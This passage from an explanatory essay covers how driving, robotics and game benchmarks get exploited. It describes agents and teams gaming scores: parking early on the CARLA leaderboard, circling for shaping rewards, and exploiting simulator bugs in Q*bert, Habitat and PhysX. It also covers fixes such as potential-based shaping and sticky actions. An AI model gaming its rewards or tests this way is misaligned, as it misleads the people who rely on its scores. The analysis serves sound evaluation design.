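Good drivers had less reason to stop. PDM-Lite, a rule-based program used as the expert driver, completed 92 percent of the distance with an average penalty factor of 0.44 and scored 40.2. Since 0.44 is above 0.37, stopping at a fixed distance would probably not have helped it. But the learned models on the leaderboard were all much weaker drivers. The best scored 6.9 and completed 18.1 percent of its routes.

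Zimmerlin and colleagues concluded from these low completion figures that all the good entries were stopping early, "either explicitly or implicitly". The figures alone don't prove this, because a car that crashes and gets stuck also leaves most of its route undriven. However, getting stuck can help a score as much as parking does, so a team that doesn't know about the loophole may still submit a version that gets stuck early, because that version scored highest. Zimmerlin and colleagues exploited the loophole deliberately, published the method and proposed a fix.

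The rules for stopped cars did little to discourage this strategy. If a car took no action for 180 seconds of simulated time, the leaderboard ended the route, kept the score so far and moved on, with no penalty for the blockage. The leaderboard did penalize slow driving, but only each time a car completed a quarter of the route, so a car that stopped at 11.5 percent never reached the first check.

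### What the 2025 formula repaired

CARLA changed the formula in March 2025, with version 2.1 of the leaderboard. The organisers said participants had learned over time to score highly by ending the simulation partway, and so were looking for "the best possible moment to stop" instead of improving the driving. The organisers blamed the exponential penalty and replaced it with one they described as linear. They expected this to make early stopping ineffective, and advised against comparing scores across the two versions.

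Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, each type of infraction has a weight, and the penalty factor is

1 / (1 + the sum of the weights of all infractions).

The score is still route completion multiplied by this factor. The new weights leave the cost of a single infraction almost unchanged.

| Infraction | Factor in version 2.0 | Weight in version 2.1 | Factor after one infraction in version 2.1 |
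|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The formulas diverge when infractions accumulate. Ten collisions with vehicles reduce the old factor to 0.006, but the new one only to 1/(1 + 7) = 0.125.

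If infractions are evenly spread along the route, the new formula never rewards stopping. Let *k* be the total weight of the infractions in an average kilometre. The score after a fraction *x* of the route is

*S*(*x*) = 100*x* / (1 + *kLx*),

and its slope is 100 / (1 + *kLx*)², which is always positive. The next table applies both formulas to the same imaginary car on a route of 10.295 km. Its only infractions are collisions with other vehicles, at about 1.65 per kilometre, which corresponds to *I* = 0.43 under the old formula.

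| Distance driven (km) | Share of route (%) | Score in version 2.0 | Score in version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 1.18 | 11.5 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 29.1 | 2.3 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 48.6 | 0.7 | 7.2 |
| 10.295 | 100 | 0.02 | 7.7 |

However, driving the last 5.3 km raises the score by only 0.6 points, so stopping would score higher if the second half were slightly more dangerous.

### A clean first half followed by two collisions

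Real routes have easy and hard stretches. Suppose a car drives the first half of a route without an infraction but would hit a pedestrian and another vehicle in the second half. If it finishes, its penalty factor is 1/(1 + 1.0 + 0.7), and it scores 37. If it stops at the halfway point, its penalty factor stays at 1, and it scores 50.

The rules for a stopped car do not change this result. Version 2.1 still ends the route after 180 seconds without action and lists no weight for a blocked car. The penalty for slow driving, now a weight of up to 0.4, still applies only when the car completes a quarter of the route, and the parked car never completes its third quarter. Some traffic situations carry a weight of 0.4 for taking longer than four minutes, but if a car parks on reaching one, the 180-second limit will normally end the route first.

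The old formula would have given the finishing car 30 points, so the change has narrowed the gap without closing it. In general, take a car that has completed a fraction *x* of its route with infractions of total weight *W*, and expects further infractions of weight *w* before the end. Finishing scores more only if

*w* < (1 + *W*)(1 − *x*) / *x*.

A car with a clean record at 90 percent of the route gains from finishing only if it adds less than 0.11 in infraction weight. Finishing after running a single stop sign would lower its score from 90 to 80. If the same car had already collected infractions of weight 3, the limit would be 0.44, and it would still gain slightly by finishing after running a red light. The incentive to stop early used to be strongest for cars that made mistakes everywhere, but what remains of it is strongest for a car that has driven well and can recognise a stretch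 it will handle badly.

Stopping raises the car's expected score only if it can predict the collisions fairly reliably. If the two collisions in the second half happen with probability *q*, finishing has an expected score of 100(1 − *q*) + 37*q*, which is higher than the 50 for stopping unless *q* is above about 0.79.

Driving software can already produce weak warnings of this kind. In *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) trained a module to estimate the risk of a collision from recent video. In simulation it scored 0.672 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When they fed the estimate to TransFuser++ to help it drive, its score under the new formula rose from 4.44 to 5.07 and its route completion from 39.3 to 41.9 percent. A team could use the same signal to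 decide when to park, but this module would probably be too unreliable. Koran and colleagues ran all their cars without early stopping, so we can't tell from their results whether stopping early still raises the score in practice.

Their results show that a model can drive farther, with fewer collisions per kilometre, and still score lower under the new formula. One version of the model, trained from scratch with the risk signal, completed 46.4 percent of its routes and had the fewest collisions per kilometre. It scored 4.88, below the 5.07 of the version that completed 41.9 percent, because it committed more infractions of other kinds.

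Giving the parked car 50 points may not be a mistake. A passenger would rather be in a car that pulls over than in one that hits a pedestrian, and a score that always favoured finishing would reward reckless driving. But the leaderboard gives the same score to a car that stops because it can't continue safely and one that stops to protect its score. Giving blocked cars a weight above 0.35 would make finishing the better choice in the example, but it would also lower the scores of cars that get stuck through no fault of their own.

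### Other ways to score a long drive

Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different fix, the normalised driving score. It multiplies route completion by *I*, the average penalty factor per kilometre, instead of the penalty factor accumulated over the whole drive. If *I* stays constant, the score is about 100*xI*, where *x* is the fraction of the route completed, so it rises linearly until the car reaches its destination. In their tests, cars that stopped after about a kilometre received much lower normalised scores than cars that drove on.

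This version also handles the clean first half better. On a 10 km route, the two collisions give *I* = (0.5 × 0.6)^(1/10) = 0.89, so finishing scores 89 and stopping halfway scores 50. But 89 is a high score for a drive in which the car hit a pedestrian. Zimmerlin and colleagues noticed that their formula raised scores in general, and offset this by multiplying every penalty factor by 0.2, so that hitting a pedestrian counted as 0.1 instead of 0.5. With these factors, finishing scores 64, still more than stopping halfway. On a route shorter than about 6.4 km, however, stopping halfway would again score higher than finishing.

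*PlanT 2.0* (2025), a study of weaknesses in driving models, adopted the normalised score for CARLA's long routes, where repeated infractions made the original score inconsistent. It kept the official score for two other benchmarks, including Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes of about 150 metres with one dangerous situation in each. A car gains less by stopping early on such short routes, because it has few infractions left to avoid. Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, which counts only routes with a perfect score of 100, so a car that parks partway gets no credit for the route.

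Both features have drawbacks. *PlanT 2.0* notes that the success rate does not reflect how serious a failure was, so running a stop sign counts the same as hitting a pedestrian. Short routes also leave out much of what makes driving hard. Zimmerlin and colleagues reported a driving score of 84 for TransFuser++ on Bench2Drive, and Koran and colleagues argue that such short scenes do not test whether a car can keep going over a long route.

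Designers can also limit what each penalty affects. *CaRL* (2025) trains driving policies with the reward

*r* = (progress in this time step) × (penalty factors in this time step) − *T*.

The penalty factors reduce only the progress made at that moment, not the score from earlier driving. Hitting something or running a red light ends the attempt and sets *T* to 1, while standing still for more than 90 seconds ends it with *T* at 0. A car can therefore still avoid the fixed deduction by parking, but it doesn't need to park to protect its earlier score from later penalty factors.

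### Partial credit that a robot can earn in circles

A robot can also exploit credit for progress if it can earn that credit repeatedly by covering the same ground. CARLA's route completion is a percentage of a fixed route, so driving in circles cannot raise it above 100. Many training rewards have no such limit. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) taught a simulated bicycle to balance and then ride to a goal. Their first experiments rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The bicycle learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected points on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest, much as the boat in CoastRunners kept hitting the same targets.

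Adding intermediate rewards, as the researchers did for the Lego-stacking arm, is called reward shaping. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show the danger with a small example. A bicycle moves back and forth along a row of four positions, with the goal after the last one. It loses 1 point for each move along the row and earns 100 for reaching the goal. The designer then adds 3 points for every move forward along the row. Riding straight to the goal from the first position now earns 3 × 2 + 100 = 106. Moving forward one position and back earns 2 − 1 = 1, so a bicycle that repeats this more than 106 times earns more than one that rides straight to the goal.

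*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) presents a general way to prevent this. The designer assigns a number, called a potential, to every state the robot can be in. For each move, the robot receives its ordinary reward plus the potential of the new state minus that of the old one. It therefore gains points when it makes progress and loses the same number if it undoes that progress.

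Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres, and a bicycle travels around a triangle with corners A, B and C.

| Move | Distance to the goal (m) | Points if only progress counts | Points from the change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 100 to 60 | +40 | +40 |
| B to C | 60 to 80 | 0 | −20 |
| C to A | 80 to 100 | 0 | −20 |
| Whole loop | 100 to 100 | +40 | 0 |

The loop earns nothing because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. These two are equal because any loop ends where it starts.

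Most reinforcement learning algorithms also discount the future, so that a reward *t* steps away counts for only γ^*t* of its value, where γ is a number slightly below 1. The extra reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ must then be

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where Φ is the potential. Leaving out γ reopens the loophole. With γ = 0.9 and the plain differences in the table, a lap is worth 40 − 20 × 0.9 − 20 × 0.81 = 5.8 points, because the gain comes first and the losses count for less. With γ included, a lap is worth exactly as much as standing at A for the same three steps, so the bicycle gains nothing by circling.

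By the theorem, a policy is optimal with the extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it. The discounted extra rewards from an endless run add up to −Φ(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting state. This adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so their order doesn't change. Klassen points out that a nearly optimal policy therefore also remains nearly optimal.

The potential can depend only on the state, so the state has to record everything that affects it. In one experiment Klassen describes, an agent has to collect numbered flags in order and the potential rises with each flag, so the state includes the flags already collected as well as the agent's position. If there is no discounting (γ = 1), every policy must also eventually reach a final state that the agent can't leave and where it earns no more reward, and the potential there should be zero. Ng and colleagues proved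 that the form of *F* is necessary as well as sufficient. Any other added reward may change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

A common mistake is to reward the potential itself at every step. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this with rewarding improvement. If a robot receives points every second for being close to its target, and finishing stops the points, it can score more by waiting nearby than by finishing. Rewarding changes in potential removes this advantage.

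The theorem guarantees that shaping doesn't change which behavior is best under the original reward, even if that reward is flawed, so adding potentials to the points in CoastRunners would have left the lagoon as attractive as before. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts from different estimates of each action's value. A good potential is therefore a good initial estimate of future reward. In Klassen's slides, the potential for a grid where moves succeed 80 percent of the time is the negative of the approximate number of steps remaining, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

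The condition on the final state also matters for evaluations. If a benchmark gives a robot half marks for getting halfway and lets it keep them when it stops, the final potential depends on where the robot stopped, so the guarantee no longer applies to the score. A designer who wants partial credit only as a guide for training can set the potential to zero at the end of every attempt, which removes the credit from a robot that stops early. But a published score calculated this way would show only the original result, so readers could not distinguish a robot that nearly finished from one that never started. CARLA's organisers kept the partial credit, which left some incentive to stop early.

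### Charging for guesses in the Subterranean Challenge

In some tests, robots report what they find, and the designer has to decide how heavily to penalise a wrong report. The Subterranean Challenge, run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, sent teams of robots into tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves to look for objects such as backpacks, mobile phones and dummies representing survivors. Under DARPA's *Competition Rules Final Event* (2021), a report earned one point if it named the right type of object and gave its position to within five metres. A wrong report lost no points, and the team learned the result within about a second.

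Without a further rule, a team could have guessed instead of searching. In a straight tunnel 1 km long, reports every eight metres along the middle would cover everything within three metres of the centre line. That takes 125 positions, and reporting each of ten object types at every position would take 1,250 reports. A real team would have needed many more because it did not know the layout of the course, but a computer could have sent them quickly and without penalty.

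DARPA therefore limited the number of reports it would score "to discourage false reports". In the contest for physical robots, each team had 25 reports for 20 objects in the preliminary round and 45 for 40 objects in the final round. Reporting an object again after a correct report also used one up, although exact duplicates did not count in the parallel contest for simulated robots. DARPA also planned to check for guesses in other ways, and warned that it might reject reports from areas a team's robots had not explored.

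The cap penalizes wrong guesses only when a team has few reports to spare. A team that is sure of all 40 objects has five spare reports, so a sixth wrong guess loses it a point. A team that is sure of only 15 can guess wrong 30 times without losing a point. Teams could realistically have that many reports to spare. At the Tunnel Circuit, an earlier event in 2019, each of two courses held 20 objects, and a team's total combined its best run on each. According to Robohub's *Exploring the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*, the leading team scored 25 out of a possible 40 and the next scored 11. With 25 reports per run, those teams would have had 25 and 39 reports left over from their best runs.

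Spare reports help little with blind guessing, because both the type and the position have to be right, but they are useful for hedging. If a robot sees a red shape that could be a backpack or a fire extinguisher, its team can report one and, if that fails, try the other. The team will get the point as long as the position is right and the object is one of the two. DARPA accepted some of this by allowing teams to correct an earlier report after further exploration had given a better estimate.

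Subtracting points for errors would apply the same penalty per error to every team. If a correct report earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *c*, a report with probability *p* of being correct is worth sending only if *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*). With a deduction of a quarter of a point, the threshold is 20 percent. This would discourage guessing by weak and strong teams alike, but it would also discourage a team from reporting a possible survivor it was 15 percent sure of, which a rescuer might want to hear about. The cap allows such reports while the team has some to spare. However, a weak team may earn some of its points by trying alternatives, so two teams with equal scores may differ in how reliably they identify what they see.

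DARPA left time out of the points. Each run had a fixed length, and the organisers laid out the courses so that finding most of the objects required speed. Time only broke ties, so finding one more object always outranked saving time. The first tie-breaker was which team had reported its last object earliest. This rule avoids having to decide how many seconds an object is worth, which is easy to get wrong. In Klassen's example, each move loses a point and reaching the goal earns 100, so a bicycle that could choose to end its ride would score higher by quitting at once if the goal was more than 100 moves away.

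## Checking the simulator or game for bugs that earn points

A score can be wrong because of errors in the simulator, even when the success checker and scoring formula are sound. Simulators only approximate how objects move and collide, because exact calculations would take too long. Developers choose approximations that suit the movements they expect. When a robot moves in some other way, the simulator may give it energy that has no physical source, or knock away an object it had placed correctly. Video games have similar bugs, and some of those bugs award points.

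### Why a search finds bugs that people miss

People usually test a simulator by doing ordinary things in it, such as driving down a corridor or picking up a cup. A learning algorithm starts with roughly random behaviour and tries a huge number of variations, so it reaches states that no demonstration or human player would. It drops most of these variations because they earn nothing, but it keeps any that raise the score, including those that trigger a bug to do it.

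*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) contains 32 anecdotes from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, and several of the anecdotes involve simulator bugs. These algorithms score a population of designs, keep the best and make randomly altered copies of them. In one case from the 1990s, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could swim. His simulator used Euler's method, which advances time in small steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. This worked well for typical movements, but errors built up when something moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small parts of their bodies, and the errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

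A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring shows how much the speed of a movement matters. The weight's energy should stay constant, but Euler's method multiplies it at every step by

1 + (2π*fh*)²,

where *f* is the number of bounces per second and *h* is the length of a step in seconds. With steps of one millisecond, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 4 percent in a second, which a tester might not notice. A weight that bounces ten times a second ends that second with about 50 times its original energy.

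Shortcuts that save computing time can create the same kind of bug. Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells in a simulator that took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have very few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground, and the simulator pushed them back out hard enough to make the robots vibrate across the floor.

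Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem in such cases is that designers assume something false, which they can also do outside simulators. A real traffic system could fail the same way if its designers assumed that the routing software had no bugs.

### Landing an aircraft with no force

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts a 1997 case, now a standard example, in which Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design software for stopping aircraft on the deck of an aircraft carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums to stop the aircraft smoothly. Designs scored well if they put little stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot.

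Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect designs almost at once, even for heavy bombers. This was suspicious, and the evolutionary algorithm seemed to have no faults, so Feldt checked the simulator. Some designs applied a force that would probably have destroyed a real aircraft, but the number was too large for the computer to store. The value rolled over to zero, as a mechanical odometer does after its highest reading, and the simulator recorded no stress.

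A simple calculation could have caught this automatically. Stopping a mass *m* travelling at speed *v* within a distance *d* takes an average force of at least *mv*²/2*d*. A 10-tonne aircraft that lands at 60 metres per second and stops within 100 metres needs at least 180,000 newtons, so a recorded force of zero is impossible.

### A million points in Q*bert

Another well-known case comes from Atari games, a common test for learning algorithms in the 2010s. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) tested an evolution strategy, a simple type of evolutionary algorithm, on eight of them. In each round, 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network played the game. The algorithm combined the changes from the best 50, giving the top scorers the most weight, and started the next round from the result. Each training run used 400 processors for ten hours.

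In Q*bert, the player completes a level by jumping between platforms. One trained network completed the first level and then kept jumping, apparently at random. Instead of moving on to the second level, the game made the platforms blink and raised the score to nearly a million, compared with an earlier best of around 24,000. The game's counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times. Chrabaszcz and colleagues identified the bug by watching the recordings, but could not explain it.

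The bug was hard to trigger even for the network that had learned to use it. In 30 test games that differed only in a short random wait at the start, the network scored poorly in 22. The other eight, at nearly a million points each, account for almost all of its average of 263,242 (standard deviation 433,050). The median would have been low. The other two training runs with the same settings averaged 16,673 and 5,137, which suggests that the successful run found the bug by luck.

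### Sliding along walls in Habitat

A simulated robot can exploit a fault and still earn a plausible score, so the fault may show only in tests on a real robot. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) studied Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces that researchers had used for a navigation contest. They scanned a laboratory room with three arrangements of obstacles and loaded the scans into Habitat. They tested nine navigation models on the same routes in the simulator and on a small wheeled robot. The real runs took about 40 hours.

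All but one of the models reached the goal nearly every time in the simulator, but their success rates varied widely on the real robot. One cause was that Habitat let robots slide along walls they hit instead of stopping. Many simulators and games do this because it makes movement smoother for people at the controls. The models had learned to slide along walls to take shortcuts, but the real robot's bump sensors stopped it when it touched anything.

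Sliding also distorted the measured length of the route. The contest weighted each success by the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the robot's path. Habitat measured each move as a straight line from start to end, even if the robot had slid around an obstacle and the line passed through a wall. Suppose the shortest path is 10 metres and a robot travels 12. It should earn 10/12, or 0.83, but if the straight lines add up to only 10 metres, it earns a perfect 1.

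Kadian and colleagues measured how well the simulator predicted real results by correlating the two across the nine models. A correlation of 1 means that real results rise in exact proportion to simulated ones, and 0 means there is no such relationship.

| Comparison of simulated and real results | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation of path-weighted scores | 0.603 | 0.875 |
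| Pairs of models in the opposite order (of 36) | 9 | 5 |

The improved figures are probably a little optimistic, because Kadian and colleagues chose the sliding and noise settings that gave the highest correlation on the same nine models. They also say that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world, but in that room sliding harmed the comparison between models more than it harmed their average performance. On the real robot, the three models trained with sliding had path-weighted scores between 0.58 and 0.64, within the range of 0.33 to 0.74 for the six trained without it.

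Sliding stayed on by default even after the loophole was discovered. Most published code for image goal navigation, in which a robot has to find the place shown in a photograph, switched it off, but a few projects did not. One of these had reported excellent results from a small network with no preliminary training in comparing images. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf, 2025) tested this type of network with sliding on, and it succeeded in 83.6 percent of attempts, close to the 90.5 percent of a larger network with such training. When the researchers trained and tested both with sliding off, the small network's success rate fell to 31.7 percent and the larger one's to 81.7 percent. Sliding was meant to affect only movement, but it had hidden a large difference in how well the networks compared images.

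Simulator results can also be misleading for reasons other than sliding. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) used the same kind of correlation to compare simulated and real results on four tasks, mostly involving robot hands and arms. The correlation was −0.475 for an existing simulated benchmark, so models that did better in simulation tended to do worse in reality. It was 0.895 for simulations built to match the real conditions more closely. Several conditions changed at once, so the result doesn't show which ones mattered.

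### A can thrown out of its basket

A simulator bug can also take points away. One task in RoboTwin, the robot-arm benchmark whose success checkers Song and colleagues audited, is to put a can in a basket. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an attempt in which the policy placed the can correctly and let go. In one four-millisecond simulation step, the can's speed then rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The benchmark recorded a failure, and even a perfect success checker would have done the same, because the can had flown out of the basket.

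A camera would show the can flying but not what launched it, because the can's speed jumps between two frames. Zhou and colleagues therefore built SimuGuard, which records every simulation step. It flags an object that suddenly starts moving after a contact, unless the robot or gravity could explain its speed. To check for gravity, it calculates √(2*g*Δ*z*), the speed of an object that has fallen freely through a height Δ*z*, and keeps the flag only if the object is moving more than 1.5 times as fast. SimuGuard can also replay an attempt exactly, then again with one setting changed.

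With these replays, the researchers traced the problem to a single number in PhysX, the physics engine that RoboTwin uses. PhysX divides each object into small pieces and calculates the distance between pieces with the help of triangles. It ignores a triangle with corners *a*, *b* and *c* as too small to be useful if

|*ab* × *ac*|² ≤ 2^(−23),

with lengths in metres. The left side is the square of twice the triangle's area. For a right-angled triangle with two sides of length *s*, it equals *s*⁴, so PhysX ignores such a triangle if those sides are shorter than about 1.9 cm. The pieces of a thin basket wall are small enough for this to happen. The calculation then ends early with the wrong points, and PhysX may report a deep overlap between two pieces that aren't touching.

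In the can task, the typical false overlap was 21.5 mm, although the pieces were typically 15 mm apart. PhysX removes an overlap in a single four-millisecond step, which for 21.5 mm requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second. A later version of PhysX lowers the threshold to 2^(−46), so it ignores such triangles only if their sides are shorter than about 0.35 mm. With that threshold, all 20 false contacts the researchers had traced disappeared, and four real ones remained.

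The false contacts accounted for most failures in five tasks that involve putting objects into thin-walled containers. These sudden ejections occurred in 40 of the 44 failures by the policy LingBot-VA, and also in 19 of its successes, since an ejected can may land back in the basket. Zhou and colleagues replayed these attempts with the same robot movements but limited the speed at which PhysX pushed the ejected object away. This turned 21 of the 40 failures into successes and 10 of the 19 successes into failures. The bug therefore lowered the policy's success rate overall, and there is no sign that any policy had learned to use it.

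The bug also affected RoboTwin's scripted expert. The benchmark had skipped 22 scenes of the can task because the expert failed in them. An ejection occurred in 16 of those failures, so the bug was changing which scenes the policies were tested on.

The researchers compared several ways of correcting the scores on the five tasks.

| Method | LingBot-VA (%) | HyVLA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original results | 83.1 | 90.0 |
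| Replay affected attempts with the speed limit | 87.3 | 91.0 |
| Drop affected attempts | 98.0 | 95.6 |
| Run new attempts with the speed limit always on | 87.1 | 78.4 |
| Run new attempts with the corrected threshold | 98.0 | 94.0 |

Dropping the affected attempts reverses the order of the two policies, mainly because it removes 40 of LingBot-VA's failures. Leaving the speed limit on throughout changes the tasks themselves, and LingBot-VA's success rate on one of them fell from 90 to 50 percent. The corrected threshold removes the false contacts without these side effects. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts with the corrected threshold and 89 without it, while its results on 39 other tasks barely changed. The four-point gap between the policies in the last row may be due to chance, since HyVLA succeeded in 196 of 200 further attempts.

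### Choosing a response

Patching the bug is the best response when the designers can find its cause and the simulator is supposed to represent the real world. The patch was one switch in Habitat and one constant in RoboTwin. But a patch fixes only the fault it targets. The corrected version of PhysX still removes real overlaps in a single step, and in a test where a heavy cube landed on a light one, the light cube shot away at 63 metres per second. Once one bug is patched, the algorithm may also find another. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a collaboration with physicists in which an evolutionary algorithm searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched their model to prevent this, but gave up on the collaboration after the algorithm found an arrangement that broke a different physical law.

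A patch can also make a task harder to learn. When Monaci and colleagues trained and tested the small network with sliding off, it succeeded in 31.7 percent of attempts. Training it with sliding on raised its success in the same test to 54.6 percent, and further training with sliding off raised it to 65.7 percent. They suggest that robots that keep getting stuck rarely see the goal, so they learn little about recognising it. The larger network gained nothing from training with sliding. A benchmark can therefore allow sliding in training, where it may help, and switch it off in the test.

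If the designers can't repair the simulator, they can forbid the behaviour that triggers the bug. This works if they can describe the behaviour precisely, but a new rule can have its own loopholes. In experiments with an evolutionary algorithm for repairing software, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use. The algorithm produced programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses no processor time.

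Adding noise works best against exploits that depend on an exact sequence of actions. In Q*bert, small changes to the starting conditions stopped the exploit in 22 of 30 games, but the network's average score was still about 11 times the previous best. Some Atari tests go further by repeating the player's actions at random. Noise does little against an exploit that works almost anywhere, such as sliding along a wall. When Kadian and colleagues added random errors to the simulated robot's movements, the correlation between simulated and real results was highest with no added noise, possibly because their noise did not resemble the real robot's errors.

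Another option is to stop an attempt when it breaks a physical limit. This suits clear violations, such as the aircraft that stopped without any force, and designers don't need to know the cause. It is harder to set the limit and decide what a stopped attempt should score. Human reviewers agreed with 37 of 40 SimuGuard flags in the can task, but on two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, only 26 and 30 percent of the flags they checked were real. Automatic stops on those two benchmarks would mostly have interrupted sound attempts. Scoring a stopped attempt as zero makes sense if the policy gained from the bug, but in RoboTwin it would have penalized policies for simulator errors. A fairer rule is to have a person check the recording and then repeat the attempt in a repaired simulator.

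Finally, the designers can accept the exploit as part of the game. Human speedrunners, who compete to finish video games as fast as possible, often rely on glitches, and many of their leaderboards have separate categories for runs with and without them. Accepting an exploit makes the most sense when the game doesn't stand for anything else. A simulated wall in Habitat represents a real wall, so a score earned by sliding along it is misleading about real robots, whereas a player who uses a glitch to earn a million points in Q*bert is still playing the game as it exists. Accepting the exploit also spares the designers from deciding which surprising strategies count as bugs, which can be difficult. For example, the same evolution strategy found a second trick in Q*bert, in which the player jumps off the platform so that an enemy follows it to its death. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the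 player loses a life but earns enough points to win one back, which sounds like a legitimate trade. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* instead describes a bug in which the game fails to count the lost life.

The main problem with accepting exploits is that a single one can dominate a combined score. Suppose a benchmark covers 50 games and divides each score by the previous best. An entrant that only matches the previous best on 49 games, but averages 263,242 points in Q*bert, gets an overall score of 1.2. One bug makes it appear 20 percent better at Atari games in general. Publishing separate results with and without known glitches, as speedrunners do, would avoid this, but someone would have to watch the recordings to sort them.

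## Choosing test cases that shortcuts and memory cannot pass

A benchmark with an accurate simulator and a correct success checker can still give high scores to systems that lack the ability it is meant to measure. This happens when its test cases are too predictable. A policy may have memorised them, or it may use a shortcut, which is a way to score well without the ability. Designers can change the test cases to prevent this, but each kind of change prevents only some of these problems.

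### Replaying moves in Atari games

The Atari 2600 console had no source of randomness, and neither did the Arcade Learning Environment, the software researchers used to test learning algorithms on Atari games. Each game started in the same state, and the same actions always had the same result. A program could therefore find one good sequence of moves and repeat it without using the screen images.

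Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, described a program designed to do this, called the Brute. It stored the games it had played, replayed the best one so far, and occasionally tried a random action in search of a better result. In an earlier comparison, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. A policy can also come to depend on the loophole by accident. Machado and colleagues cite an evolved game player that did much worse once experimenters added a little randomness.

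Their remedy, which they called sticky actions, was to make the controls unreliable. At each step, the game carries out the policy's chosen action with probability 1 − ς and repeats the previous action with probability ς. They set ς to 0.25, so a new action takes effect a third of a step late on average. A policy that watches the screen can adjust to the delay, unlike a fixed sequence of actions. If the sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that all 20 changes take effect on time is 0.75^20, or about 0.3 percent.

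The researchers compared the Brute with DQN, a neural network that chooses its actions from recent screen images.

| Game | Brute, original game | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, original game | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
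| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Other forms of randomness worked less well. A random wait at the start leaves the rest of the game predictable, and programs like the Brute still do well. Replacing some actions with random ones can ruin good play in games such as Q*bert, where one wrong jump takes the player off the platforms. With sticky actions, a careful player can send a "do nothing" command before it reaches the edge, which will probably take effect in time.

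*Dopamine* (2018), a software package for this kind of research, turned sticky actions on by default. Sticky actions usually lowered the scores of the two algorithms tested in the paper but did not change which was better.

Sticky actions do not test whether a policy can play a game it was not trained on, or whether researchers tuned their algorithm to the 60 games in the collection. To avoid such tuning, Machado and colleagues recommended choosing an algorithm's settings on one group of games and testing it on the others.

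### Planning a drive without cameras

A driving model can score well without memorising anything if the test cases are easy to guess. Researchers often used nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes, for open-loop tests. In these tests, a model predicts the car's path over the next three seconds but never controls the car. The main metric was the average distance between the predicted path and the human driver's path. In a closed-loop test, such as those in CARLA, the model controls the car, so its mistakes affect its later inputs.

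*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes an "impractical toy", a small neural network that predicted a car's path from 21 numbers and no camera images. The numbers described the car's recent positions, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The predicted paths were off by an average of 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD-Base, a much more complex model that used cameras as well as the car's motion. The small network's paths led to slightly more collisions, 0.19 percent against 0.14, a difference of only two or three cases in 4,819.

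The network's error was still only 0.35 metres when either of two inputs that might have explained its low error by giving away part of the answer was removed, one at a time. The first was the command, which came from the recorded future and was "left" whenever the car was about to move more than two metres to the left. The second was the past positions, which might have revealed something about the human driver's plan. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran this second test, with the command restored, in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*

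Li and colleagues found that 73.9 percent of the nuScenes data was straight driving, where the car's current motion is a good guide to the next three seconds. A rule that continued straight at the current speed had an error of 0.83 metres, compared with 1.03 metres for UniAD, a well-known camera-based model, when UniAD did not receive the car's motion.

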